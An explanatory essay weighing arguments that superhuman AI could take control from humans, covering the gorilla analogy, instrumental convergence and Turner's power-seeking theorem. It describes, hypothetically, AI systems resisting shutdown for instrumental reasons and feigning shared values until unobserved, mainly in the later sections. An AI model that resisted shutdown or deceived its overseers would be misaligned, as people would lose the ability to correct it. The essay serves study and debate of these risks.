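# Would AI more intelligent than humans be a threat? The arguments and the public's response

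## What the claim says and what its terms mean

Superintelligence is the usual name for an AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every mental task. Nobody has built one, but many researchers think such a system could take control from humans. This worry is about as old as computing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, lists Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener among the people who raised it early.

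People who argue that a machine much smarter than any human would be dangerous often point to what humans have done to other animals. Skeptics often reply that smart people do not run the world. Professors answer to deans, engineers answer to managers, and few heads of government were the best mathematicians in their class. Both sides have a point, but they disagree partly because the first means something much broader by "smart" than the second does.

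### The four premises

Spelled out, the claim rests on four premises:

1. AI will come to exceed human intelligence by a wide margin (the capability premise).
2. Intelligence of that order brings power (the power premise).
3. The AI's aims may conflict with human aims (the conflict premise).
4. Humans could not correct the AI in time (the correction premise).

Together, the four premises support the conclusion that AI may take control from humans. Because the conflict premise contains a "may", the argument shows only that this is possible, and how likely it is depends on how sure one is of each premise. The argument also needs all four premises. A superintelligence would not be a threat if it wanted nothing humans would object to, or if people could still switch it off when it misbehaved.

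In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) broke a very similar argument into steps and grouped the objections by step. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future.) The same grouping works here.

Some people reject the capability premise outright and expect that machines will never get that far. A subtler objection is that some tasks have little headroom, Grace's term for room for improvement above human level. Tic-tac-toe has none, because a competent human already plays perfectly. Weather forecasting may have little, because the atmosphere is chaotic and greater intelligence would extend forecasts by only a few days. Grace guesses that the tasks that matter have a lot of headroom, though she does not think this is obvious. Others accept that AI will surpass humans but dispute when. *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016),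 an introduction for lay readers, quotes the AI researcher Andrew Ng comparing the concern to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and replies that a population that keeps doubling looks comfortably small until a few years before it reaches its limit.

The argument from human hierarchies, that smart people do not run the world, is an objection only to the power premise. Grace makes a version of it. She says intelligence helps in gaining power, but so do money, social standing, allies and a reputation for being trustworthy, and she knows of no reason why an advantage in intelligence must eventually outweigh a disadvantage in all of those. The strength of this argument depends on how capable the capability premise assumes AI to be. If all AI systems together are slightly more capable than the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann, Grace thinks they probably cannot take over the world.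 If they are as capable as a million human civilisations, she thinks they probably can. So two people can disagree about whether intelligence brings power because they are picturing different amounts of intelligence.

People who dispute the conflict premise say that a machine has no desires of its own, or that its makers will give it good ones. Grace offers an argument for the second reply. Programs that learn from photographs what human faces look like almost never produce a face without a nose, so a program that learns human values from examples might learn them similarly well. But she adds that training might instead produce a system that understands its situation and pretends to share our values until it no longer has to. Unlike a few deformed faces, such a system would be harmful and hard to spot.

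"Just switch it off" and "keep it locked up" are objections to the correction premise. Another is that monitoring will catch and prevent dangerous behaviour, a view the *International AI Safety Report 2026* ascribes to some experts. The problem with locking the system up is that people build AI to use it. *Superintelligence FAQ* describes a superintelligence sealed in a cave, whose keepers ask it for a cancer cure and then inject millions of people with whatever chemical it names. The speed of AI progress also matters to this premise. Much of the fear of a sudden takeover assumes that AI will improve AI in a rapid loop, but Grace points out that feedback loops run at very different rates; technology has long helped to improve technology.

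One of Grace's objections applies to the argument as a whole rather than to a single premise. The argument seems to work just as well if "AI" is replaced with "corporation" throughout, because corporations pursue goals, can do things far beyond any individual, and have aims that differ from the public's. Yet corporations have not ended the world. One could reply that they consist of people, who restrain them, or that they are not clever enough, but then the argument about AI has to include that difference. Grace concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but she does not see how anyone could infer from this argument that an existential catastrophe is overwhelmingly likely.

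### Three things people call intelligence

The first is test intelligence, skill at the abstract problems in IQ tests. In *Universal Intelligence*, which seeks a definition that fits both machines and people, Legg and Hutter (2007) trace modern tests to the French psychologist Alfred Binet, who in 1905 gave children 30 short tasks such as counting coins and remembering digits. The tests are among the most reliable in psychology, and they predict school performance well. But an IQ score ranks a person against other people. Test-makers set the average at 100 and, in the United States, usually set the standard deviation (the typical spread around the average) at 15, so a score of 130 is two standard deviations above the average. An AI "with an IQ of 1,000" would be 60 standard deviations above the average, which is not a meaningful rank in any population. Legg and Hutter reject IQ as a measure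 for machines for roughly this reason. Some machines might outperform others by many orders of magnitude, and the comparison group would keep changing.

Legg and Hutter propose the second sense, goal-achieving ability. They collected psychologists' definitions of intelligence and found that these shared the idea of an individual succeeding at something in surroundings it does not fully know. They concluded that intelligence is an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", where an agent is anything that perceives and acts, such as a person, a dog or a program. The definition does not specify which mental abilities an agent must use. Memory, planning and reasoning count because they help it achieve goals, and a machine might rely on abilities that humans lack.

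They then turned this into a single score that combines an agent's success across many environments. It gives simple environments more weight, following Occam's razor (prefer the simplest explanation that fits). *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and good decisions in many settings but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. This objection matters because the weights determine how much each success counts. An agent that is excellent at tidy puzzles but very bad at parliamentary politics could score high or low depending on the weights.

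The third sense is skill in science and technology, such as writing software, proving theorems and designing drugs. People often treat this skill as the whole of machine intelligence and picture a superintelligent AI as a brilliant nerd with no social sense. *Superintelligence FAQ* objects that persuasion is also a skill, and that a mind far beyond ours might learn it. That is possible, but whether a system trained mostly on code and mathematics does learn it depends on the training, not on how we define intelligence.

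An argument can go wrong by switching between these senses. Suppose someone argues that AI systems are becoming more intelligent because they keep getting better results on hard tests, that intelligence means getting what one wants, and that AI systems are therefore becoming better at getting what they want, whatever humans think about it. The first step is about test intelligence and the second is about something else. If intelligence simply means getting what one wants, then "intelligence brings power" is true by definition, and a dictator who has had his way for thirty years must be highly intelligent. We cannot predict what a machine will do from a statement that is true by definition. The argument then depends on the capability premise, which would now have to be that machines are getting better at getting what they want, and test results do not show that.

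Sceptics can make the same mistake in the other direction when they argue that a superintelligence would not rule because professors do not. In that argument, intelligence means test intelligence or scientific skill, but a superintelligence, as defined above, would also be better than the best humans at negotiating, organising and lying.

Legg and Hutter's wording avoids the problem if all of it is applied. The dictator gets his way in one environment, where the army obeys him. In a foreign city, without money or a title, his results might be ordinary. The ability to achieve goals depends on how well an agent does from many starting points, so it differs from the advantages the agent already has. On that reading, the power premise is a real question about how much more the abler agent gets from the same starting position.

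This report therefore defines power without mentioning intelligence, as the ability to decide what happens even when others object, through force, wealth, authority or persuasion. Grace objects that most versions of the argument use "power" and "control" vaguely, and that one party can gain control without another losing any. She is right about many uses of the words. A new vaccine, for example, gives everybody more control over disease. The definition includes "even when others object" because the dispute is about the kind of power that lets one side prevail over another.

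### Loss of control, misuse and extinction

People often confuse these three terms, both in arguments and in survey questions. Loss of control is a state in which humans can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their wishes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it similarly, as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Its main discussion excludes a slower, "passive" kind, in which people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that they lose control without a struggle.

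Misuse is harm done by people who use AI as a tool. When a criminal uses a chatbot to write malicious code, for example, the chatbot stays under the criminal's control. Misuse could turn into loss of control if someone deliberately instructed an AI to escape oversight. But the argument from human hierarchies has no bearing on ordinary misuse. Even if the argument were correct and no AI could ever gain power for itself, AI-assisted crime would be just as much of a problem.

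Extinction risk is the chance that AI kills all humans, though surveys word it in different ways. Either loss of control or misuse could in principle lead to extinction, so someone who tells a pollster that AI might end humanity may be picturing a rebellious machine or a terrorist with an engineered virus. Loss of control does not have to end in extinction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats extinction as one of the most severe of many possible results, and notes that experts disagree widely, with some finding it plausible and others dismissing it.

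The same assessment gives three conditions for losing control. An AI must have the necessary capabilities, it must tend to use them harmfully, and people must deploy it where it has the opportunity to do so. The first two conditions correspond roughly to the capability and conflict premises. The third isn't one of the four premises, but it bears most on the power premise. An AI that people have allowed to start up new computers in the cloud has opportunities that a customer-service chatbot lacks.

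### How capable AI is in late 2026

AI in late 2026 is expert at many things but still uneven. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) judges Anthropic's latest model to be "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done on a computer. When asked to launch a business, the model screened 22 ideas, read the public agendas of 201 local governments and produced a plan that would have impressed Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, if it had come from a team of his MBA students. He stopped before finding out whether the model could run the business, which would have been a better test of its ability to achieve goals. The model also built a course website that was accurate but joyless, and did not detect that flaw.

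Tests of real work show a similar pattern. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) of the research group Epoch AI gave models tasks from their own jobs, and the leading models scored 65% on average. Hong's November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), included newer models and found that none of six met Epoch's standard for employees. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, reports fast gains in the skills needed for AI research and growing difficulty in measuring them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the length of task leading models could complete had been doubling every four months, but that METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations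 useful. These systems are not superintelligent. They are improving fastest at tasks where a computer can check the answer, and a computer cannot check much of what wins power among people, such as judging whom to trust.

### Terms for reading the polls

Surveys provide evidence on whether the public shares the worry, which is a separate question from whether the worry is sound. Some use a probability sample, in which researchers pick people at random, for instance from a list of home addresses, so that everyone on the list has a known chance of selection. Others use an opt-in panel of people who signed up to answer surveys, often for small payments. Pollsters adjust a panel's results to match the population in traits such as age and education, but they cannot fully adjust for whatever makes someone volunteer. In surveys about AI, a taste for spending time online could plausibly affect the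 results.

The margin of error measures how far a survey result may differ from the true figure because of chance in who was sampled. For a simple random sample, it is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of people asked, which is about 3 percentage points for 1,000 people and half that for 4,000. The margin is usually set wide enough to include the true figure in about 19 samples out of 20. It doesn't cover errors caused by a badly worded question or a panel made up largely of enthusiasts.

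A forced-choice question makes people pick between two stated options, such as "AI will stay under human control" and "AI will escape human control". Even people who have never thought about the matter have to pick one, so the results can make opinion look firmer than it is.

In a message experiment, researchers randomly assign people to read different texts, or no text, and then ask everyone the same questions. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average before they read anything, so if their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the texts caused the difference. Most people answer within minutes of reading, though, and any change in their opinions can reverse by the following week.

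## The argument from human dominance over other animals

Humans are weaker than gorillas and slower than horses, yet people decide where gorillas may live and which horses may breed. The usual explanation is that humans are cleverer. If that is right, a machine much cleverer than humans might gain the same kind of control over them. This common argument for the power premise is older than the computer.

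### From Butler to the gorilla problem

Samuel Butler, an Englishman farming sheep in New Zealand, published an early version of this argument in a letter to a Christchurch newspaper in 1863, four years after Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. "In the course of ages we shall find ourselves the inferior race," he wrote (the letter is reprinted in *Canterbury Pieces*). He predicted that humans would become to machines what horses and dogs are to humans. He expected the machines to treat people well, since they would need people to feed them, repair them and build new ones, but he still called for the destruction of every machine. It is unclear how much of this he meant. Two years later he argued in the same newspaper that machines are extra limbs for the human body, not rivals to it. In 1872, after working the idea into his novel *Erewhon*, he called it "obviously absurd" in a letter to Darwin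 and said he had developed it for fun.

Alan Turing took it more seriously. In a BBC broadcast of May 1951, he compared the danger that thinking machines might supersede us to the same danger from pigs or rats, but said the danger from machines was much closer. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), he added that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He concluded, "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control," and cited *Erewhon*.

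The statistician I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Turing's, gave a reason why the gap between machine and human intelligence might grow large, without using the comparison with animals. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all such activities could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good (1965) concluded in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* that such a machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", as long as it was obedient enough to explain how people could control it.

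The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the comparison its modern form in *Superintelligence* (2014): "Other animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws, but we have cleverer brains." He wrote that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and that the fate of humans would depend in the same way on a superintelligent machine. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, called this the gorilla problem in a TED talk, *3 principles for creating safer AI* (2017). He imagined gorillas meeting to discuss whether their ancestors had been wise to produce humans, and deciding it was a terrible idea. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he defined the problem as "whether humans can maintain their supremacy and autonomy" alongside machines with substantially greater intelligence.

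### The second species argument

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, gave the argument its other name in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), where he warned that humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. The research group AI Impacts later broke the argument into steps. In AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* (2024), of which Katja Grace is the main author, it runs roughly as follows:

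1. Humans dominate other animals primarily because of their "superior cognitive and coordination abilities".
2. So a new "species" that surpassed humans in these abilities would dominate them as they dominate other animals.
3. AI will essentially be such a "species".
4. Therefore AI will dominate humans.

The weak step is from 1 to 2, which turns an explanation of how one species became dominant into a rule about any species that might follow. The argument also omits the conflict and correction premises, so even if it succeeds, it doesn't show that the dominant AI would want anything that people object to. Ngo's own version does include the conflict premise. He expects AI systems to pursue large-scale goals that by default differ from what people want. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) calls the species comparison the most succinct argument for AI risk and also "very far from airtight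 logic". He uses it as an intuition pump, a vivid case that prompts a judgement without proving it.

AI Impacts lists three counterarguments. First, human dominance may come more from culture and stored knowledge than from individual brains. Second, more intelligent animals do not generally dominate less intelligent ones. Elephants, for example, are much cleverer than beetles but have not obviously dominated them. Third, powerful countries control weaker ones without wiping them out, and most colonised countries have eventually become independent.

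A longer page, AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, adds that "cognitive abilities" is too broad a term. A calculator is better than any human at arithmetic but does not dominate humans. Ngo's wording avoids this objection because he refers to AI surpassing humans at "the types of tasks by which we maintain and exert that control". But using his wording requires identifying those tasks, which depends on how humans came to dominate other animals.

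### Did cleverness put humans in charge?

*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) describes and challenges the standard view that humans dominate other animals because of their general intelligence. On this view, human thinking can solve nearly every kind of problem, while a bat's echolocation solves only one, so humans can remake any habitat to suit themselves instead of adapting to one.

The timing of human dominance fits this view badly. People with brains as large as ours have existed for well over 100,000 years. They may have hunted many large animals to extinction, but for most of that time they were few and lived by gathering and hunting. Farming, cities and engines came in the last 12,000 years or so, without any growth in the brain. Cleverness doesn't bring other animals much control either. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) cites evidence that crows and their relatives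 solve problems about as well as chimpanzees do, but neither group dominates other species.

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. Ten tasks were about the physical world, such as tracking a reward under moving cups, judging which of two plates held more, or picking a tool that would work. The other six were social, such as following someone's gaze, finding a reward that someone pointed to, or copying a trick for getting a reward out of a tube. On the physical tasks, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68% right, and the orangutans 59%. On the social tasks, the children got about 74% right, and the apes 33 to 36%.

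At an age when children already learn from other people far better than apes do, they are no better than chimpanzees at working out how objects behave. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have specialised social skills for learning what their group knows, and that a general increase in brainpower does not explain the pattern. However, human experimenters tested both the children and the apes, and having to read the behaviour of another species may have lowered the apes' social scores. The study also cannot explain why human adults are so much better than chimpanzees at physical problems. The cause might be language and teaching, or simply the brain maturing.

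Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist, argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that shared, accumulated culture explains most of humans' dominance over other animals. One of his cases is the Burke and Wills expedition, which ran out of food in the Australian interior in 1861. The local Yandruwandha people ate a fern called nardoo, among other foods. The explorers copied them but apparently missed steps in the preparation that make nardoo safe, and Burke and Wills died with food all around them. They were not stupid, but they lacked a recipe that no individual could have worked out in the time available.

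Henrich also makes the point with two imaginary tribes. A "Genius" has a one in ten chance of coming up with a useful invention in a lifetime, and a "Butterfly" has a one in a thousand chance. But a Genius has one friend to learn from, while a Butterfly has ten, and either has a 50% chance of learning the invention from each friend who knows it. If p is the share of a tribe that ends up with the invention, then for the Geniuses p = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5p, which gives 18%. A Butterfly goes without the invention only if they neither invent it nor learn it from any of their ten friends, which works out to p = 99.9%.

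The real-world evidence is less clear. According to The Inquirer's *Our collective brain*, after rising seas cut Tasmania off from the Australian mainland about 10,000 years ago, the islanders lost, or never developed, bone tools, fitted clothing, boomerangs, spear-throwers and durable boats, while technology on the mainland kept advancing. We would expect this if small, isolated populations cannot maintain complicated skills. Krist Vaesen and colleagues dispute explanations based on population size in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016). People may also stop using a tool because local conditions have made it less useful.

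Culture and brains are in any case hard to separate, since a chimpanzee raised among books still cannot read them. *The Cognitive Niche* (Pinker, 2010) treats intelligence, social life and language as traits that evolved together. Language, for instance, made know-how more valuable because people could trade it. On that account, the first step of the second species argument is roughly right if "coordination abilities" include teaching, talking and remembering as a group, but wrong if it means that individual humans reason their way to dominance.

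### What the cultural explanation implies for AI

Skeptics often use the cultural explanation to reassure people about AI. In *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk on his website Idle Words, the programmer Maciej Ceglowski complains that people who worry about AI treat intelligence as a property of single minds, when it is spread across a whole civilisation. He says that if Intel's best chip designers were stranded on a desert island, it would be centuries before they could make a chip.

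That is a good reason to doubt that a single brilliant AI, cut off from everyone else, would be a threat. But language models, unlike the stranded chip designers, start with much of what people have accumulated, because they learn from an enormous quantity of human writing. If Herrmann and colleagues are right that the human advantage begins with a talent for learning what others know, then that talent is more important to watch in machines than their scores on puzzles.

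Machines can also share what they learn more easily than people can. An AI's skills are stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and anyone who has the file can copy it. A human expert needs years to teach one apprentice part of a skill. In Henrich's model, copying would make everybody a friend and raise the chance of learning from a friend from one half to one. Among 50 Geniuses, the chance that at least one makes the invention is above 99%, and once one does, all 50 have it.

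This calculation overstates what the machines can do, for two reasons. It assumes 50 independent attempts, but identical copies of a model tend to have the same blind spots. Models also mostly do not change their weights as they work, so what one copy learns on a job reaches the others only through written notes or later training. How much copies can do by working together is a separate question, but humans are clearly not the only ones who can accumulate knowledge.

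The desert island objection is still partly right. Civilisation depends on power stations, mines, chip factories and workers as well as knowledge, and an AI that has read everything about chip-making still needs somebody to run the factory. Butler made this point in 1863, arguing that machines would need humans until they could reproduce without them. The cultural explanation therefore suggests that AI is more capable of matching human dominance in the long run, but more dependent on humans until then.

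### Elephants, cats and emus

The argument is about power over other species. Intelligence seems only weakly linked to success if success means numbers or staying power. Ants have little intelligence, yet Patrick Schultheiss and colleagues estimated in 2022 that they outweigh all the world's wild birds and mammals combined. But ants have little power over humans. Undark's *When Artificial Intelligence Gets Too Clever by Half* retells Stephen Hawking's analogy of engineers who flood an anthill while building a dam and don't notice. Ants as a whole survive such treatment because they are everywhere and breed fast. Humans are everywhere too, but they breed slowly and need a great deal of land and water, so they are more like gorillas than ants.

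Elephants are a harder case, because they are clever, strong and social but do not dominate other animals as humans do. One can reply that intelligence brings dominance only past some threshold, perhaps the point at which each generation can build on the last, which humans reached and elephants did not. This reply defends the first step of the argument but weakens the second. If crossing a threshold is what mattered, AI and humans may both be past it, and nobody knows whether there is a higher one. A superintelligence might be to us as we are to elephants, or it might be more like a very well-organised rival country.

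In his best-known examples, Ceglowski says that Stephen Hawking could not have got an unwilling cat into its carrier, because he could neither persuade it nor pick it up. A new AI would be in a similar position, since it would be sitting on a server and would have to talk people into things. Einstein could have tried to grab the cat, but that would not have drawn on his knowledge of physics, and the cat might have resisted successfully.

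The cat wins this contest, but it has little power. Humans decide what it eats, whether it breeds and whether it sees a vet, and they usually get it into the carrier in the end with a towel or some food. Hawking could have asked someone to move the cat. Talking to the cat works poorly because cats do not understand sentences, but people do, and current AI systems write fluently in human languages. Ceglowski's doubt that a much smarter entity could think like a human any better than we can think like a cat was more persuasive in 2016, before machines had learned from so much human writing. He is right that an AI, however clever, needs hands, money or people willing to act for it, and whether it gets them depends partly on us.

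He then turns to the Emu War of 1932, when Australian soldiers with machine guns tried to cull emus that were damaging crops, and the birds scattered and mostly got away. Ceglowski presents this as a comic defeat, and the military operation did fail. But the government later paid bounties, and hunters claimed more than 57,000 of them in six months of 1934. The small emus of King Island and Kangaroo Island had already died out in the nineteenth century, after Europeans arrived. Mainland emus survived partly because Australia is vast and partly because nobody was determined enough to wipe them out. A much more intelligent side can lose a particular fight, but the weaker side cannot count on it to give up.

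The objection about colonies has a similar flaw. Many colonised peoples regained independence, but their colonisers were also human, and the colonised could acquire the same weapons, schools and political ideas. Others nearly disappeared. British colonisation destroyed most of Tasmania's Aboriginal population within a few decades. The colonists' advantage came from guns, ships, diseases and reinforcements rather than better brains, which supports Henrich's view of where power comes from but is not reassuring about AI.

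### Apes did not design humans

The Taipei Times (2024), restating the gorilla problem, notes that the ancestors of gorillas gave rise to the human line by pure chance, whereas people are building AI on purpose. Russell's joke about the gorillas' meeting leaves out this difference, which is important because designers can choose what they make, test it and stop. Bostrom himself says humans have the advantage of making the first move. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, thought the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

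This seems to be the most important difference between the two cases, and it is a reason to expect humans to fare better than the gorillas did. How much better depends on how well developers can control what they build, since they do not write an AI's aims into it line by line. According to AI Impacts, they start with a random system and repeatedly modify it towards the behaviour they want, without understanding the mechanisms that result. Dog breeders worked in a similar way and got animals that mostly like people. But the breeders were much cleverer than the dogs and had thousands of years to correct their mistakes.

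Humans and AI also did not evolve alongside each other, which could make AI either less or more of a threat. Gorillas and people compete because both need land and food. A machine needs neither for its own sake, though it does need electricity and space for computers. But a shared history may protect the weaker side. Africa kept more of its large mammals than Australia or the Americas did, and one explanation is that African animals had evolved alongside human hunters and learned to avoid them, while animals elsewhere had no experience of humans when skilled hunters arrived. Humans have had no similar chance to adapt to machines more intelligent than themselves.

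### How far one example can go

The comparison with animals does show that mental abilities can bring power. Gorillas are much stronger than people, but people have power over them. It also shows that a species can lose control of its future without going extinct. Mountain gorillas had no say in whether people would protect them, but because people decided to, their number has grown from a few hundred in the 1980s to more than 1,000.

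Human dominance over other animals does not show that a superintelligence must end up in charge. Humans are the only species that has ever dominated the planet, and a single example is compatible with several explanations. Perhaps any large enough gap in ability is decisive, or perhaps it was decisive in this case only because humans could accumulate knowledge and no other species was in a position to restrain them. AI, by contrast, will appear among people who already own the factories and can anticipate it.

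The comparison also doesn't help predict when AI might take control. After evolving modern-sized brains, humans took more than 100,000 years to control most of the Earth's land, largely because they accumulated knowledge slowly and repeatedly lost it. Machines that can copy their knowledge could take control much faster. But they could also be delayed for a long time by the lack of power stations and factories that run without human staff.

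## Whether a machine would need a wish to dominate

The comparison with gorillas gives a reason to think that a more capable species could take control, but not that a machine would want to. Humans had appetites long before they had civilisation, whereas a program that beats every chess grandmaster shows no sign of wanting power. Several well-known sceptics argue that a machine with no wish to dominate would not come into conflict with people, however intelligent it became, and that the conflict premise is therefore false.

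### An urge with an evolutionary history

Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist, and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, argued in Scientific American's 2019 article *Don't Fear the Terminator* that intelligence does not produce a drive to dominate. They describe intelligence as an adaptation that, like horns or sharp claws, helps an animal get what it already wants. They write that people tend to associate intelligence with dominance because our ancestors were social and often violent primates, whose intelligence helped them rise in rank and have offspring.

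If we had descended from some other clever animal, we might not assume that intelligence brings a wish to dominate. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy. Orangutans mostly live alone, and the females do not seek dominance. In both species males fight over access to females, and Zador and LeCun suggest that dominance-seeking is linked more closely to testosterone than to intelligence. An AI has no testosterone and did not evolve under pressure to survive. Zador and LeCun conclude that its intelligence can serve whatever goals people set, and that even armies of superintelligent robots would stay under human command.

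Steven Pinker made the same point in 2015, writing that "being smart is not the same as wanting something." He accused writers of AI dystopias of projecting an "alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, and found it telling that they rarely imagine an AI that can solve problems but has no desire to dominate anyone. Torres (2017) quotes the passage in order to rebut it in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*.

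This is a good objection to much science fiction, and to anyone who infers from human history that all intelligent things want to dominate. It is less convincing when applied to how people make AI. These systems are shaped by training rather than natural selection, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. A system that gives up easily scores badly, so training can favour persistence even though nobody is selecting for survival. Language models also learn from human writing, which contains plenty of ambition and rivalry for them to imitate.

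LeCun is still unworried in 2026, but he now gives other reasons. He blames recent incidents with AI agents on poor oversight and design and calls them "totally preventable" (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He also dismissed an AI takeover as science fiction, saying that current AI is not clever enough to control humanity and that progress is too gradual for an all-powerful system to appear suddenly (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). These objections to the capability and correction premises could be right, but they leave open what a more capable system would have reason to do.

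### Means that serve almost any aim

The standard reply accepts Pinker's point that intelligence does not determine a machine's goal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. A superintelligence might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom and Pinker disagree about whether we can predict anything about an agent whose goal we do not know.

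Bostrom thinks that agents with very different aims would share some instrumental goals, which are things wanted because they help with another aim. An agent whose aim lies some way in the future can usually do more for it by continuing to run, so it has a reason to keep running even if it places no value on its own existence. Money, computing power and better technology would also help with most aims. And if someone changes the agent's aim, its future self will work towards something else, which is a loss judged by its present aim.

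Stephen Omohundro had made a similar argument in 2008. He called such tendencies "basic drives", meaning that they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom thinks the word "drive" is misleading, because it suggests an inner urge. Most people fill out their tax returns because not doing so would get in the way of other things they want, and nobody would say that they have a drive to do it. On this account, an AI could resist shutdown without any urge to survive, because being shut down would get in the way of its other goals.

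Some sceptics argue that a machine without feelings cannot want anything. Torres replies with an example from Olle Häggström, a scholar of existential risk, who asks whether a heat-seeking missile needs emotions to strike its target. In this argument, "wanting" an outcome only means choosing actions because they lead to it.

How much an agent gains from surviving depends on how large its aim is. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes Stuart Russell's "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead", but adds that survival helps a coffee-fetching robot only until it has fetched the coffee. A system that had to supply a whole country with coffee for a century would have much more use for money, land and a guarantee that nobody would turn it off, so the argument applies mainly to systems with broad, long-term aims.

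The argument also needs adjusting for software. Bostrom notes that a program that can easily copy itself may care little about whether a particular copy survives, as long as something continues to pursue its aim. An agent might even change its own aim, he says, for example to convince others that it will keep a bargain. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a philosophy paper, goes further and argues that rationality does not require agents to preserve their goals at all, because an agent that has dropped a goal is not failing to pursue any goal it still has. That may be right about what counts as irrational, but an agent that plans ahead still has the goal while it is deciding whether to allow the change, and it can see that the change would make the goal less likely to be achieved.

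### A worked example

An agent can prefer to stay on without any wish to survive, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose an agent can either let people switch it off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose any of n other outcomes. We know nothing about its aim, so we draw the value it places on each outcome independently from the same continuous distribution. Staying on is best whenever the most valuable outcome is one of the n. Each of the n + 1 outcomes is equally likely to be the most valuable, so staying on is best with probability n/(n + 1).

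If shutting down and staying on each lead to one outcome, the chance that the agent prefers to stay on is 1/2. The chance rises to 3/4 if staying on makes three outcomes available, and to 99% if it makes 99 available, because the agent can choose among them. If staying on instead led to one of the three outcomes at random, and the values came from a symmetric distribution such as a bell curve, the agent would prefer to stay on only half the time.

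Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a much more general result in 2021. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets it out before criticising it. An agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as

Power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

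V* is the largest total reward the agent could collect starting from s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because the agent already has it. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. The fraction at the front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Power is therefore roughly how well an agent could do from a given position, averaged over the goals it might have.

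Turner and colleagues define what "most" aims favour by shuffling a set of rewards among the states. In the example with three outcomes besides "off", there are 24 ways to assign four different values to the four outcomes. "Off" gets the highest value in six of them, and in the other 18 the agent does best by staying on. They proved that a similar pattern holds much more widely. If the futures available from one state include a relabelled copy of those available from another, the first state has at least as much power under most shuffles. When two moves lead to separate regions, the move to the region with more options also tends to be the better one. Researchers usually model shutdown as a state with no exit, so most shuffles favour avoiding it.

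The theorem is about keeping options open. Turner and colleagues also conjectured, but did not prove, that far-sighted agents would tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents". Their "power" is also different from the power to prevail over others. Thorstad points out that an agent could seek power in their sense to benefit humanity, save the whales or drink green tea.

### Developers do not pick aims by lottery

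The main criticism is that trained systems do not get their aims at random. Thorstad imagines a choice between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping these values would make him a robber, but it does not follow that he narrowly escaped being one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options increases the number of rearrangements that favour crime, but does not make him any more likely to commit a crime. His upbringing shaped his values, just as training shapes an AI's.

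In the worked example, training a system to switch off when asked could make a large difference. Suppose the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and training adds 0.5 to the value of switching off when asked. With three alternatives, the probability that staying on is best falls from 75% to about 27%. With 99 alternatives, it falls from 99% to about 49%. These figures depend on the shape of the distribution. With a bell curve, which has no upper limit, enough alternatives would outweigh any fixed bonus. The figures also assume that training gives the system this preference, when it might only teach the system to behave well while people are watching.

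Thorstad has another objection to counting outcomes. He replaces the off state with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. By the same reasoning as before, the agent would now choose Dreamland under most shuffles, so developers could make an AI safe by offering it one. If an intelligent agent would instead treat Dreamland as a single outcome because its states are so alike, then the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will do, including when it faces an ordinary off switch.

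Thorstad also separates three claims that people often treat as one: that power would be useful to an agent, that the agent will seek it, and that it will seek enough of it to disempower humanity. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Anyone who argues that AI will cause a catastrophe in this way has to show that it would have no such scruples, or would override them.

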